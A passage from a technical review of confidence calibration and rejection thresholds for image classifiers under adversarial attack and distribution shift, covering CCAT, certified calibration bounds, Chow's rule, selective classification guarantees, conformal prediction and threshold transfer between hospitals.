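Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train a network to be unsure about attacked images instead of training it to classify them correctly. Their method, CCAT for short, fills half of each batch with clean images, which keep their ordinary labels, and half with attacked ones. For an attacked image with true class $y$ and perturbation $\delta$, the target probability of class $k$ is

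$$t_k = \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[k = y] + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\max_j |\delta_j|}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

and the loss is the cross-entropy against this target, $-\sum_k t_k \ln p_k$. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 41% if the largest pixel change is a tenth of the budget, 15% at a quarter of the budget and 10% at the full budget, the same as for every other class. The training attack looks for the perturbation that gives a wrong class the highest probability, because confident wrong answers are the ones that get past a threshold.

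Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to be highly confident in the true class up to the edge of the perturbation budget, and attacks often succeed just beyond it. Stutz and colleagues argue that a uniform output is more sensible to extrapolate beyond the budget. When they gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7, the confidence of their CCAT network soon dropped and stayed low between the two digits, while an adversarially trained network remained highly confident throughout.

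A uniform target also avoids contradictory labels. Suppose 80% of the images are identical and belong to one class, the other 20% are identical and belong to another, and an attack can turn either kind into the other. Adversarial training then assigns both labels to both kinds of image, so the network always predicts the common class and misclassifies 20% of the images. CCAT's target for attacked copies gives both classes equal probability, so the network classifies every clean image correctly, with a confidence of 0.9 on the common kind and 0.6 on the rare kind.

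Stutz and colleagues set each network's threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images it classified correctly. The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates, in per cent, among the answers that passed the threshold. Under attack, an image counts as an error if any attack produced a wrong answer that passed.

| Images | Standard | Adversarially trained | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, before any rejection | 8.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 |
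| Clean | 7.4 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Per-pixel attack, budget 0.03 (used in training) | 100.0 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Per-pixel attack, budget 0.06 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Euclidean attack, length 2 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Attack on up to ten pixels | 84.7 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Corrupted (CIFAR-10-C) | 12.3 | 16.2 | 8.5 |

CCAT's confidence is unusually good at flagging errors on clean images. If each threshold rejects exactly 1% of correct answers, the first two rows imply that it also rejects about 37% of CCAT's errors, compared with 13% for the standard network and 9% for the adversarially trained one. CCAT also does much better than the adversarially trained network against kinds of attack that neither saw in training.

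On CIFAR-10, CCAT was slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack it was trained on. More than two thirds of the images that could pass the threshold had a misclassified version that also passed. A larger network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had an error rate of only 43.5% in the same test. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, CCAT did better than ordinary adversarial training, with an error rate of 39.1% against 56.0%. CCAT therefore seems more useful when the type of attack is unknown than when it is known in advance.

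These error rates also leave out attacked images that the network would have classified correctly but now rejects. CCAT should be easy to attack if the goal is only to make the system reject good images, because it trains the network to lose confidence after a small perturbation.

### Attackers who know the rule

A rejection rule can look reliable only because nobody has attacked the rule itself. Stutz and colleagues therefore used seven attacks, most adapted to produce confident wrong answers, and repeated some from many starting points, for 84 runs in total. On SVHN, the most successful single run gave CCAT an error rate of 23.6%. Taking the worst result for each image across all runs raised it to 39.1%. The same change raised the adversarially trained network's error rate only from 52.1% to 56.0%.

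Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. But the gap also means that individual searches often miss errors, so a better search might find more than 39.1%. CCAT encourages an almost flat output near the edge of the budget, which leaves a gradient-based search little gradient to follow. Very large logits similarly made text classifiers look robust.

More elaborate measures of uncertainty can also fail under attack. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. Such a network can represent both uncertainty between known classes, such as cat and dog, and uncertainty because an image is unlike anything in training. The researchers used the certainty of this output to identify correct predictions on CIFAR-10. The area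 under the precision-recall curve was between 93% and 99% on clean images, but between 8% and 38% under PGD attacks of Euclidean length 0.5.

Part of that drop comes from lower accuracy, which lowers precision even if the ranking is no worse. But these attacks aimed only to change the label, and an attacker who also targeted the model's certainty could presumably do more damage.

### Estimating the probability of the true class

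Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, start from an ideal score that no user can compute, the probability that the network gives to the true class. (The CIFAR-10 network with the 70% ECE comes from a different paper by Pang and colleagues.) They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and set the threshold to keep 95% of the right answers. These are the accuracies in per cent:

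| Training and images | All answers | Accepted by confidence | Accepted by true-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 95.36 | 98.40 | 100.0 |
| Standard, PGD | 0.22 | 0.18 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial, clean | 82.67 | 87.39 | 96.55 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 53.58 | 57.23 | 88.75 |

Even this ideal score makes mistakes on the adversarially trained network, because its confidence is often low. The network might give the true class a probability of 0.30 in a right answer, with every other class lower, and 0.40 in a wrong answer, with another class at 0.45. Such a mistake cannot happen when both answers have a confidence above ½, because the true class then has more than ½ in the right answer and less than ½ in the wrong one.

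Pang and colleagues estimate the ideal score by adding a small second output $A$, between 0 and 1, that uses the same internal features as the classifier. They multiply $A$ by the confidence $p$ and train the product $pA$ to match the true-class probability $p_y$, using a two-class cross-entropy loss. The ideal second output is therefore $A^* = p_y/p$, which is 1 for every right answer. For a wrong answer, the true class has probability at most $1-p$, so $A^*$ is at most $(1-p)/p$.

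Their separation theorem assumes that, for some $\xi \in [0, 1)$, $A$ and $A^*$ either differ by at most $\xi/2$ or are within a factor of $2/(2-\xi)$ of each other. If the confidence $p$ also exceeds $1/(2-\xi)$, the product $pA$ is above ½ for every right answer and below ½ for every wrong one.

For a right answer, both versions of the assumption give $A \ge 1-\xi/2$, so

$$pA \;\ge\; p\,\frac{2-\xi}{2} \;>\; \frac{1}{2}$$

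For a wrong answer, the version that limits the difference gives

$$pA \;\le\; pA^* + \frac{p\,\xi}{2} \;\le\; (1-p) + \frac{p\,\xi}{2} \;=\; 1 - p\,\frac{2-\xi}{2} \;<\; \frac{1}{2}$$

The version that limits the ratio gives

$$pA \;\le\; \frac{2(1-p)}{2-\xi} \;<\; \frac{2(1-\xi)}{(2-\xi)^2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}$$

where the last step holds because $(2-\xi)^2 = 4(1-\xi) + \xi^2$. For example, if $\xi$ is 0.5, the second output may be off by 0.25 and the confidence must exceed 0.667. At a confidence of 0.7, a right answer then has a product of at least 0.525 and a wrong one at most 0.475.

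The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. At a confidence of 0.9, $A^*$ is 1 for a right answer and at most 0.11 for a wrong one, so a second output within 0.25 of $A^*$ already shows whether the answer is right. The theorem does not show that the second output stays that accurate on attacked images, and a user cannot check this without the true label.

Pang and colleagues suggest that learning $A$ this accurately may be easier than learning to classify attacked images, though they cite earlier work arguing that a robust rejection rule could be about as hard to learn as a robust classifier. They report that the second output raised the accuracy of accepted answers under several attacks, including ones designed to evade it. Those tests are better evidence that the method works than the theorem is, but they cover only the attacks they tried.

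The confidence threshold can also reject many correct answers, because adversarially trained networks are rarely very confident. Lowering the temperature lets more answers past the threshold but also changes the true-class probabilities, so the second output has to be accurate for the rescaled probabilities.

### Softer labels for easily attacked images

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) use attacks to improve calibration on clean images. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they measured how large a Euclidean perturbation it took to change a standard network's answer on each clean test image, then sorted the images into ten equal groups by that distance.

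Mean confidence was above accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest for the images easiest to attack, and the ECE was close to zero for those hardest to attack. On ImageNet, however, the most easily attacked tenth of images was fairly well calibrated, which Qin and colleagues think may be due to the larger training set. The probabilities from five separately trained networks also varied more for easily attacked images.

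Confidence alone may explain some of this pattern. In a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to the decision boundary is proportional to the logit margin, so sorting by distance gives the same order as sorting by confidence. Real networks are not linear, but the two rankings probably overlap a lot.

Their training method uses label smoothing, which lowers the target for the true class below 1 and shares the rest among all the classes. Ordinary label smoothing uses the same target for every image. Qin and colleagues give each of the ten groups its own target $t_r$ and update it after each pass through the data:

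$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \alpha\,(\text{confidence}_r - \text{accuracy}_r)$$

The confidence and accuracy come from held-out images that are equally easy to attack, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the target changes. If a group has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 lowers its target from 1 to 0.98. The target keeps falling as long as the group remains overconfident. Sorting the training images by confidence would not work as well, because a trained network is nearly 100% confident about almost all of them.

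Qin and colleagues report better calibration than with earlier forms of label smoothing, particularly on shifted images. But their network never trains on perturbed images, and defences that only soften the labels have failed against stronger attacks. A user who rejects the network's low-confidence answers would still have to test that rule against an attacker who looks for confident errors.

### Attacks that change confidence but not the answer

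An attacker can also damage calibration without changing any predicted label. Accuracy then stays exactly the same, so someone who monitors only accuracy would notice nothing. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of four such attacks, using a version of the ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin. The table gives it in per cent:

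| Network and budget | Without an attack | Lowest under the four attacks | Highest under the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255), standard | 3.06 | 2.49 | 18.79 |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255), adversarially trained | 20.69 | 11.92 | 25.59 |
| ImageNet (2/255), standard | 3.70 | 1.06 | 47.23 |
| ImageNet (2/255), adversarially trained | 9.03 | 0.91 | 13.54 |

Adversarial training limits how much attacks worsen calibration. On ImageNet, the worst attack adds about 44 points to the standard network's ECE but only 4.5 points to the adversarially trained network's. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained network is worse calibrated without an attack than the standard network is under the worst attack. Much of the adversarially trained network's error is probably underconfidence, which a better temperature could reduce. The adversarially trained networks have their lowest ECE under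 an attack that raises confidence in the predicted class, which supports this explanation.

The attack that most damages the standard networks lowers the probability of the true class. This makes right answers less confident and can make wrong answers more confident, which harms the ranking as well as the calibration. Emde and colleagues did not report AUROC for these attacks, so the size of the effect on ranking is unknown.

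### Bounding how far confidence can move

A certificate is a bound that covers every perturbation within a budget, including ones that nobody has tried. Many certificates rely on the Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which an output can change as the image changes. Let $g(x)$ be the network's confidence on image $x$, and let $R$ be the longest Euclidean perturbation allowed. Then

$$|g(x+\delta) - g(x)| \;\le\; L\,\lVert\delta\rVert \;\le\; LR$$

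With $L = 0.5$ and $R = 0.1$, for example, a confidence of 0.90 must stay between 0.85 and 0.95. The predicted label cannot change either, because the attack would have to cross a point where the two leading classes tie and confidence is at most ½.

If no confidence in a group changes by more than $LR$, the group's mean confidence also changes by at most $LR$. If the predicted labels also stay the same, accuracy does not change, so the gap between mean confidence and accuracy can grow by at most $LR$.

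The ECE is harder to bound because answers can move between bins. Suppose ten answers all have a confidence of 0.7 and seven are right, so the ECE is zero. An attacker who can move each confidence by 0.1 lowers the right answers to 0.6 and raises the wrong ones to 0.8, without changing any labels. If 0.6 and 0.8 fall in different bins, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.4 and 0.8, and the ECE rises to 0.52. If they fall in the same bin, the ECE is only 0.04, and the attacker could do more damage by moving all ten confidences in the same direction, which gives an ECE of 0.10.

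The Brier score, the average squared difference between an answer's confidence and its correctness (1 or 0), has a simple worst case. If each confidence must stay between $l_n$ and $u_n$ and no label can change, the highest possible score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right)$$

In the example, the Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.304. Emde and colleagues call this worst-case value the certified Brier score. For the ECE, they search over the confidences and the assignment of answers to bins. This search only approximates the worst case, so the true value can be higher.

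Emde and colleagues bound each confidence using randomised smoothing, which combines the network's outputs on many noisy copies of an image. Their certificates therefore apply to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The certificates cover only Euclidean perturbations and predictions whose labels provably stay the same. They hold for a particular labelled dataset and don't guarantee calibration on new images. Emde and colleagues report that training on simulated calibration attacks can improve the certified values.

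### CalCErt's bounds for each bin

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, apply the Lipschitz argument to existing medical image classifiers without retraining them. For each confidence bin $k$, they bound the gap between accuracy $A_k$ and mean confidence $P_k$ under any perturbation of length at most $R$:

$$|A_k(\delta) - P_k(\delta)| \;\le\; \text{gap}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m_k}} + L_k R$$

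Here $\text{gap}_k$ is the gap on clean held-out images, $m_k$ is the number of those images in the bin, and $L_k$ is the largest Lipschitz estimate among them. The middle term allows for sampling error at the 95% level. With a clean gap of 0.04, 1,000 images, $L_k = 0.5$ and $R = 0.1$, the bound is 0.04 + 0.043 + 0.05, or about 0.13. With only 100 images, the middle term grows to 0.136 and the bound to about 0.23. To keep images from changing bins, the method leaves out those whose confidence is within $L_kR$ of a bin's edge, so the certificate does not cover them.

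The experiments used eleven datasets, three sizes of vision transformer and a ResNet-18, with $R = 0.1$. On the eight datasets where the test images came from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the observed gap stayed within CalCErt's bound in 90% to 99% of the bins. A bound set to the gap measured on noisy or attacked held-out images held in fewer than half of the bins. On the three datasets with shifted test images, CalCErt's bound held less often, and for the ResNet-18 it held in 23% to 57% of the bins.

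The bounds are very loose, which helps explain why they usually hold. For the two smaller transformers on unshifted data, the average distance between the bound and the observed gap was 0.32 to 0.50. In a bin with confidence near 0.5, the gap cannot exceed about 0.5, so a bound that far above the observed value may rule out very little.

These bounds are also probably not certificates in the strict sense. Fillioux and colleagues estimate $L$ from the gradient of the confidence at the original image, but the gradient can be much larger elsewhere within the budget. With two classes, the confidence $p$ changes with the logit margin at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 at a confidence of 0.999 and 0.25 at the decision boundary. The estimate can therefore be far too low for the most confident predictions, which look safest.

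The bound also doesn't properly account for answers that an attack changes. Its middle term covers chance variation in the sample, but not a real fall in accuracy. A valid Lipschitz constant could rule out changes of label at high confidence, but if two classes have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39, an attack can swap them while barely changing the confidence. For the two smaller transformers, 9% or 10% of the bins exceeded the bound under three of the attacks. The middle term allows for only 5%, although sampling error in the test set could explain some of the excess. Fillioux and colleagues call the work a first step and note that it does not guarantee accuracy under attack.

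### Certifying that an attack will be detected

The detector by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, rejects images with small margins because the Lipschitz constant $L$ limits the sum of the clean and attacked margins. Suppose an attack of size at most $\varepsilon$ changes the network's answer from class $a$ to class $b$. On the clean image, the score of $a$ exceeds the score of $b$ by at least the clean margin. On the attacked image, the score of $b$ exceeds the score of $a$ by at least the attacked margin. The difference between the two scores must therefore change by at least the sum of the margins. This difference can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the change in the whole output, which is at most $L\varepsilon$, so the sum of the margins is at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any image with a margin at or below this limit.

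The guarantee is complete only if $L$ is known. SortNet is a network designed to keep $L$ at 1. With SortNet, this rule rejected 10.5%, 31.5% and 58.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compare this with rejecting every image whose certified radius (the distance within which its label provably cannot change) is below the budget, which rejected 22%, 59% and 86%. According to the paper's formulas, the two rules should reject the same images, so the first rule's lower rejection rates may come from different constants in the calculations.

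For ordinary networks, the detector has to estimate $L$, and the guarantee holds only if the estimate is high enough for the particular attack. Checking this requires the original clean image, so a researcher can count the certified cases afterwards, but a user cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a given image.

Adversarial training also reduces the share of rejected clean images at budgets below the 0.5 reported earlier. These are the figures for the same detector and VGG16 on CIFAR-10:

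| Euclidean budget | Clean images rejected, standard training | Clean images rejected, adversarial training | Successful attacks caught, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.6% | 4.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 7.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.3 | 75.8% | 20.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 32.2% | 99.6% |

On the standard network, the detector caught every successful attack in the main test at all four budgets.

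Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to make the wrong answer's margin as large as possible. No attack on the CIFAR-10 network both changed the answer and escaped detection, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. However, at a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks that the certificate covered fell from 75% to 8.5%. A more cautious estimate of $L$ raised that share to 77.5%, but in the main test this estimate made the detector reject about two percentage points more clean images. The attacker tried to increase the margin rather than lower the estimate of $L$, so this may not have been the hardest test. The results for the adversarially trained network come from plain PGD.

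The certificate covers only attacks that change the answer. It does not cover a clean image that the network misclassifies, or an attack that lowers the confidence of a correct answer enough that the user rejects it. It is also much less useful for per-pixel budgets. On the standard VGG16, a version of the detector for per-pixel attacks caught every successful attack at a budget of only 2/255, but rejected 90.5% of clean images.

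## Setting a threshold for accepting an answer

A user of a certainty score has to choose a threshold and accept only the answers that score above it. The user can derive the threshold from how harmful an error is compared with a rejection, which requires calibrated probabilities. The user can also tune it on labelled images until few enough of the accepted answers are wrong, which requires only that correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

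### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_{\text{err}}$, a rejection costs $C_{\text{rej}}$ and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability $r$ of being wrong, accepting it costs $r\,C_{\text{err}}$ on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper than rejecting when

$$r < \frac{C_{\text{rej}}}{C_{\text{err}}}$$

Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. Under Chow's rule, if a check by a person has a weight of 2 and an error has a weight of 40, the user should accept answers with less than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the network's confidence in its top answer is calibrated, those are the answers with confidence above 0.95.

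If the person who checks the rejected images is wrong with probability $h$, a rejection costs $C_{\text{rej}} + h\,C_{\text{err}}$ on average, and the limit on $r$ rises by $h$. With $h$ at 2%, the user in the example should accept answers with up to a 7% chance of being wrong.

Some errors are also worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, which is to reject when the loss from rejecting is lower than the expected loss from the best answer. Suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a rejection 3. If a scan has a 90% chance of being benign, the expected loss is 10 for answering "benign" and 4.5 for "malignant", so the user should reject. If it has a 90% chance of being malignant, the expected loss for answering "malignant" is only 0.5, so the user should accept. Both outputs have a confidence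 of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the user can't tell from either score which one to reject.

Chow's rule can lead to very poor decisions when the probabilities are not calibrated. The earlier hypothetical network is right on 85% of images but has a confidence of 0.64 on all of them. With a cost ratio of 0.2, the user should accept every answer, since each has a 15% chance of being wrong. But a user who applied the rule to the raw confidence would reject them all, because it implies a 36% chance of error.

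However, the probabilities only have to be on the correct side of the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a user with a cost ratio of 0.2 makes the same decision whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Separate thresholds would help with the earlier network, whose confidence is 0.8 for both "cat" and "dog" answers but which is wrong on 5% of the cats and 35% of the dogs. With a cost ratio of 0.25, Chow's single threshold accepts both, while separate thresholds can accept the cats and reject the dogs.

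### Aiming for an error rate

Costs can be hard to state. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of a car's autopilot, where it is unclear what cost to assign to handing control back to the driver. They instead set a limit on the error rate among accepted answers and try to accept as many answers as that limit allows.

Franc and colleagues prove that this problem has the same kind of solution as Chow's. The best strategy accepts the answers with the lowest probability of error and rejects the rest, with a random choice at the boundary if necessary. Otherwise, the user could swap a risky accepted answer for a safer rejected one and make fewer errors at the same coverage. The user therefore needs only a score that ranks the answers by their probability of error.

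A limit on the average error rate can still allow some answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose half of the answers have a 1% chance of being wrong, 30% have a 6% chance and 20% have a 30% chance. Accepting the two safer groups gives an error rate of 2.9%. If the limit is 4%, the best strategy also accepts a random 17% of the riskiest group, which raises coverage from 80% to 83.5%. Each of those extra answers has a 30% chance of being wrong, so a user who cares about individual errors should set the threshold using costs instead.

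### Guarantees from a finite sample

To tune a threshold, the user runs the network on labelled images that it did not train on, sorts the answers by score and lowers the threshold as far as the limit allows. But the error rate on those images may be low by luck. Suppose the user fixed a threshold beforehand and then found no errors among 300 accepted answers. If the true error rate is $b$, the probability of this result is $(1-b)^{300}$. Setting it to 5% gives

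$$b = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The user can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 accepted answers without an error. For $k$ errors among $m$ accepted answers, the upper limit with confidence $1-\delta$ is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

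These limits don't hold if the user tries several thresholds and keeps the one that looks best. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range. If the limit on the error rate is below the target, the next threshold accepts more answers, and otherwise it accepts fewer. With 5,000 labelled images, the search takes 13 steps, so the method divides $\delta$ by 13 to allow for 13 chances of a lucky result. With no errors among 300 answers, this raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.8%. The correction may be too small, because the proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the earlier error counts determine which threshold comes next.

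They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 that had 93.5% accuracy. They used about 5,000 images for tuning and another 5,000 for testing, with $\delta$ set to 0.001:

| Target error rate | Published upper limit | Error rate on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.98% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

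The threshold worked on new images from the same source, but the published limits seem too low. At the 1% target, the tuning images gave about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted answers. With $\delta$ at 0.001 and 13 steps, the equation gives a limit of about 1.5%, not the published 0.99%. If the true error rate were 0.99%, a sample of this size would contain 31 or fewer errors about one time in eight, not one time in a thousand. The coverage the method can guarantee at 1% is therefore probably lower than 78%.

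Gogulapati listed every rule before looking at any calibration labels, so the labels could not influence which thresholds were tested. Five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes made 315 rules, so each rule's $\delta$ was 0.05/315. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 images, 15 of them misclassified, which gave an upper limit of 4.03% on the error rate among accepted images. On the test images, the threshold accepted 84.8%, and the classifier got 2.05% of those wrong.

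Reducing the labeled calibration set from 500 images to 250 lowered the coverage of entropy's certified threshold from 80.6% of the test images to 70.8%. With so many rules, even one that makes no errors must accept at least 171 calibration images to be certified at a 5% error rate. That is more than two thirds of a set of 250, so a few confident errors can make certification impossible. Feature distance, which ranks errors less well, had no certifiable threshold with 250 images.

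### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. The main condition for this guarantee is that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information (*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, 2024).

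In a simple version, the program gives each of $n$ labelled images the score $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$, which is high when the network gives the true class little probability. For a guarantee of $1-\alpha$, it takes the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom, called $\hat q$, and returns

$$\{\,k : 1 - p_k(x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

The new image's score is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, so it is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 999 images and a 90% guarantee, $\hat q$ is the 900th smallest score. If $\hat q$ is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30. It therefore contains two classes when the leading probabilities are 0.50 and 0.46, and it is empty when no class has a probability above 0.19.

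A user might accept an answer only when the set contains a single class, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to those answers alone. Suppose 60% of images get a one-class set, which is right 85% of the time, and the other 40% get larger sets, which contain the true class 97.5% of the time. Overall, 90% of the sets contain the true class, but 15% of the accepted answers are wrong. To limit that error rate, the user would need a method such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

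An attack breaks the guarantee by pushing the true class out of the set. If no attack within the budget can change a class's score by more than a known amount, adding that amount to $\hat q$ restores the guarantee. With $\hat q$ at 0.7 and a possible change of 0.05, the set must include every class with a probability of at least 0.25. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) calculates such sets for networks whose design limits how fast the output can change with the input. It reports smaller sets and less computation than earlier methods, including on ImageNet.

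In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) attacked the calibration images in the same way as the test images. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the prediction sets for standard networks still contained the true class often enough, but only because they included almost every class. For clean images, the same networks' sets averaged 1.03 classes on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100.

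Adversarially trained networks gave smaller sets under attack. Liu and colleagues compared PGD training with TRADES and with MART, which weights some training images more heavily. The table gives the average set size under AutoAttack, with the accuracy of the top answer in brackets:

| Training | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Caltech-256 (257) | CUB-200 birds (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
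| PGD | 2.54 (47.8%) | 14.29 (24.9%) | 23.73 (43.4%) | 17.75 (23.3%) |
| TRADES | 2.49 (50.5%) | 12.22 (26.3%) | 22.82 (43.7%) | 22.29 (22.3%) |
| MART | 3.07 (48.7%) | 15.26 (27.4%) | 28.89 (44.6%) | 25.01 (24.0%) |

They conclude that TRADES and MART often produce larger sets despite their better accuracy. MART did so on all four datasets, but TRADES produced smaller sets than PGD training on three of them.

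Set size also depends on how the network spreads probability over the wrong classes. Adding a penalty for high entropy to PGD training cut the average CIFAR-100 set from 14.29 classes to 13.29. Giving more weight to images whose true class ranked near the top, but not first, cut it to 11.61. Both changes lowered the accuracy of the top answer. Lowering entropy is safer with these sets than with a plain threshold rule, because calibration on labelled images makes the sets larger again if the network becomes overconfident.

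*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that, under specific conditions, adversarial training makes prediction sets smaller under attack. It compares upper bounds on the expected set size, which supports the conclusion but doesn't strictly prove it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are also limited in practice because a real user doesn't know in advance which attack to calibrate against.

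### When some of the inputs are attacked

A threshold tuned on clean images does not guarantee a low error rate on attacked ones. Galil and colleagues' ResNet-18 has an error rate of about 0.5% when it accepts 80% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Suppose it receives 10,000 images, 200 of them attacked, and it accepts and misclassifies all 200, which PGD comes close to achieving against standard networks. If it still accepts 80% of the clean images, its error rate on accepted images rises to about 3%.

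The network accepts 7,840 of the 9,800 clean images and gets about 39 of those wrong. It also accepts all 200 attacked images and gets every one wrong, for a total of about 239 errors among 8,040 accepted answers, or 3.0%. Coverage only rises from 80% to 80.4%, so a user who monitors coverage would probably not notice. If the user had certified an error rate of at most 1% on clean images, the true rate would pass that limit once attackers altered one image in 250.

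A stricter threshold makes this worse. Suppose the user accepts only half of the clean images, and 0.1% of those are misclassified, but the attacked images are still accepted. Then about 205 of the 5,100 accepted answers are wrong, or 4.0%.

Now compare a more robust network that accepts 80% of clean images with an error rate of 4%. It accepts only 20% of attacked images and gets half of those wrong, so 10% of all attacked images become accepted errors. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. If a share $q$ of the inputs is attacked, the error rates among accepted answers are

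$$\text{standard: } \frac{0.004(1-q) + q}{0.8(1-q) + q}, \qquad \text{robust: } \frac{0.032(1-q) + 0.1q}{0.8(1-q) + 0.2q}$$

| Share of inputs attacked | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 3.1% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 5.2% |

The robust network is the better choice if attackers alter more than about 3.1% of the images. For the WRN-28-10 pair without rejection, the equivalent figure was about 8%.

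Assuming that the robust network stops most attacks may be too optimistic, because many got past the threshold in the CIFAR-10 tests by Stutz and colleagues. If the robust network accepts 70% of attacked images and misclassifies 50% of all attacked images, the break-even share rises to 5.5%. The comparison also doesn't count the correct answers lost by rejecting attacked images.

### Thresholds at a new hospital

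A threshold tuned at one hospital can also be useless at another. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both on radiographs from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network scores each disease sign separately and flags the sign if its score is above a threshold tuned on NIH images.

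The scores still usually ranked radiographs with a sign above those without it. On the eight signs labelled at both NIH and Stanford, DenseNet-121's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. On the ten signs compared between NIH and Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were more accurate.

The thresholds transferred much less well. DenseNet-121 flagged 42.4% of the radiographs that showed edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but 0.8% at Stanford, or about one of the 121 cases there. The share of enlarged hearts that it flagged fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. For some signs, the share rose. The transformer flagged 49.5% of cases of atelectasis (partial lung collapse) at NIH and 70.0% at Stanford.

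Edema appeared in 17% of radiographs in the Stanford sample, compared with 2% at NIH. This alone can't explain the missed cases, because the share of edema cases flagged depends only on radiographs that show edema. The images, the patients or the labelling must also have differed. If edema scores were generally lower at Stanford, the model could still rank radiographs well while almost every edema case fell below the old threshold.

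Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a score's distance from its threshold could identify wrong flags. Distance had an error-detection AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69, but it was the best or nearly the best single signal at every site. Keeping only the half of the flags farthest from the threshold lowered the share that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, that share fell from 56.6% to 42.1%, still far too high to accept the flags without a check. Adding a measure of whether the network's heatmap focused on the chest raised the AUROC by at most 0.011 when they fitted the combination at NIH.

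They recommend retuning thresholds on a local labelled sample before use. For rare signs, that sample may have to be large. If 2% of a hospital's radiographs show edema, a random sample of 300 would contain about six cases, too few to set a reliable threshold.
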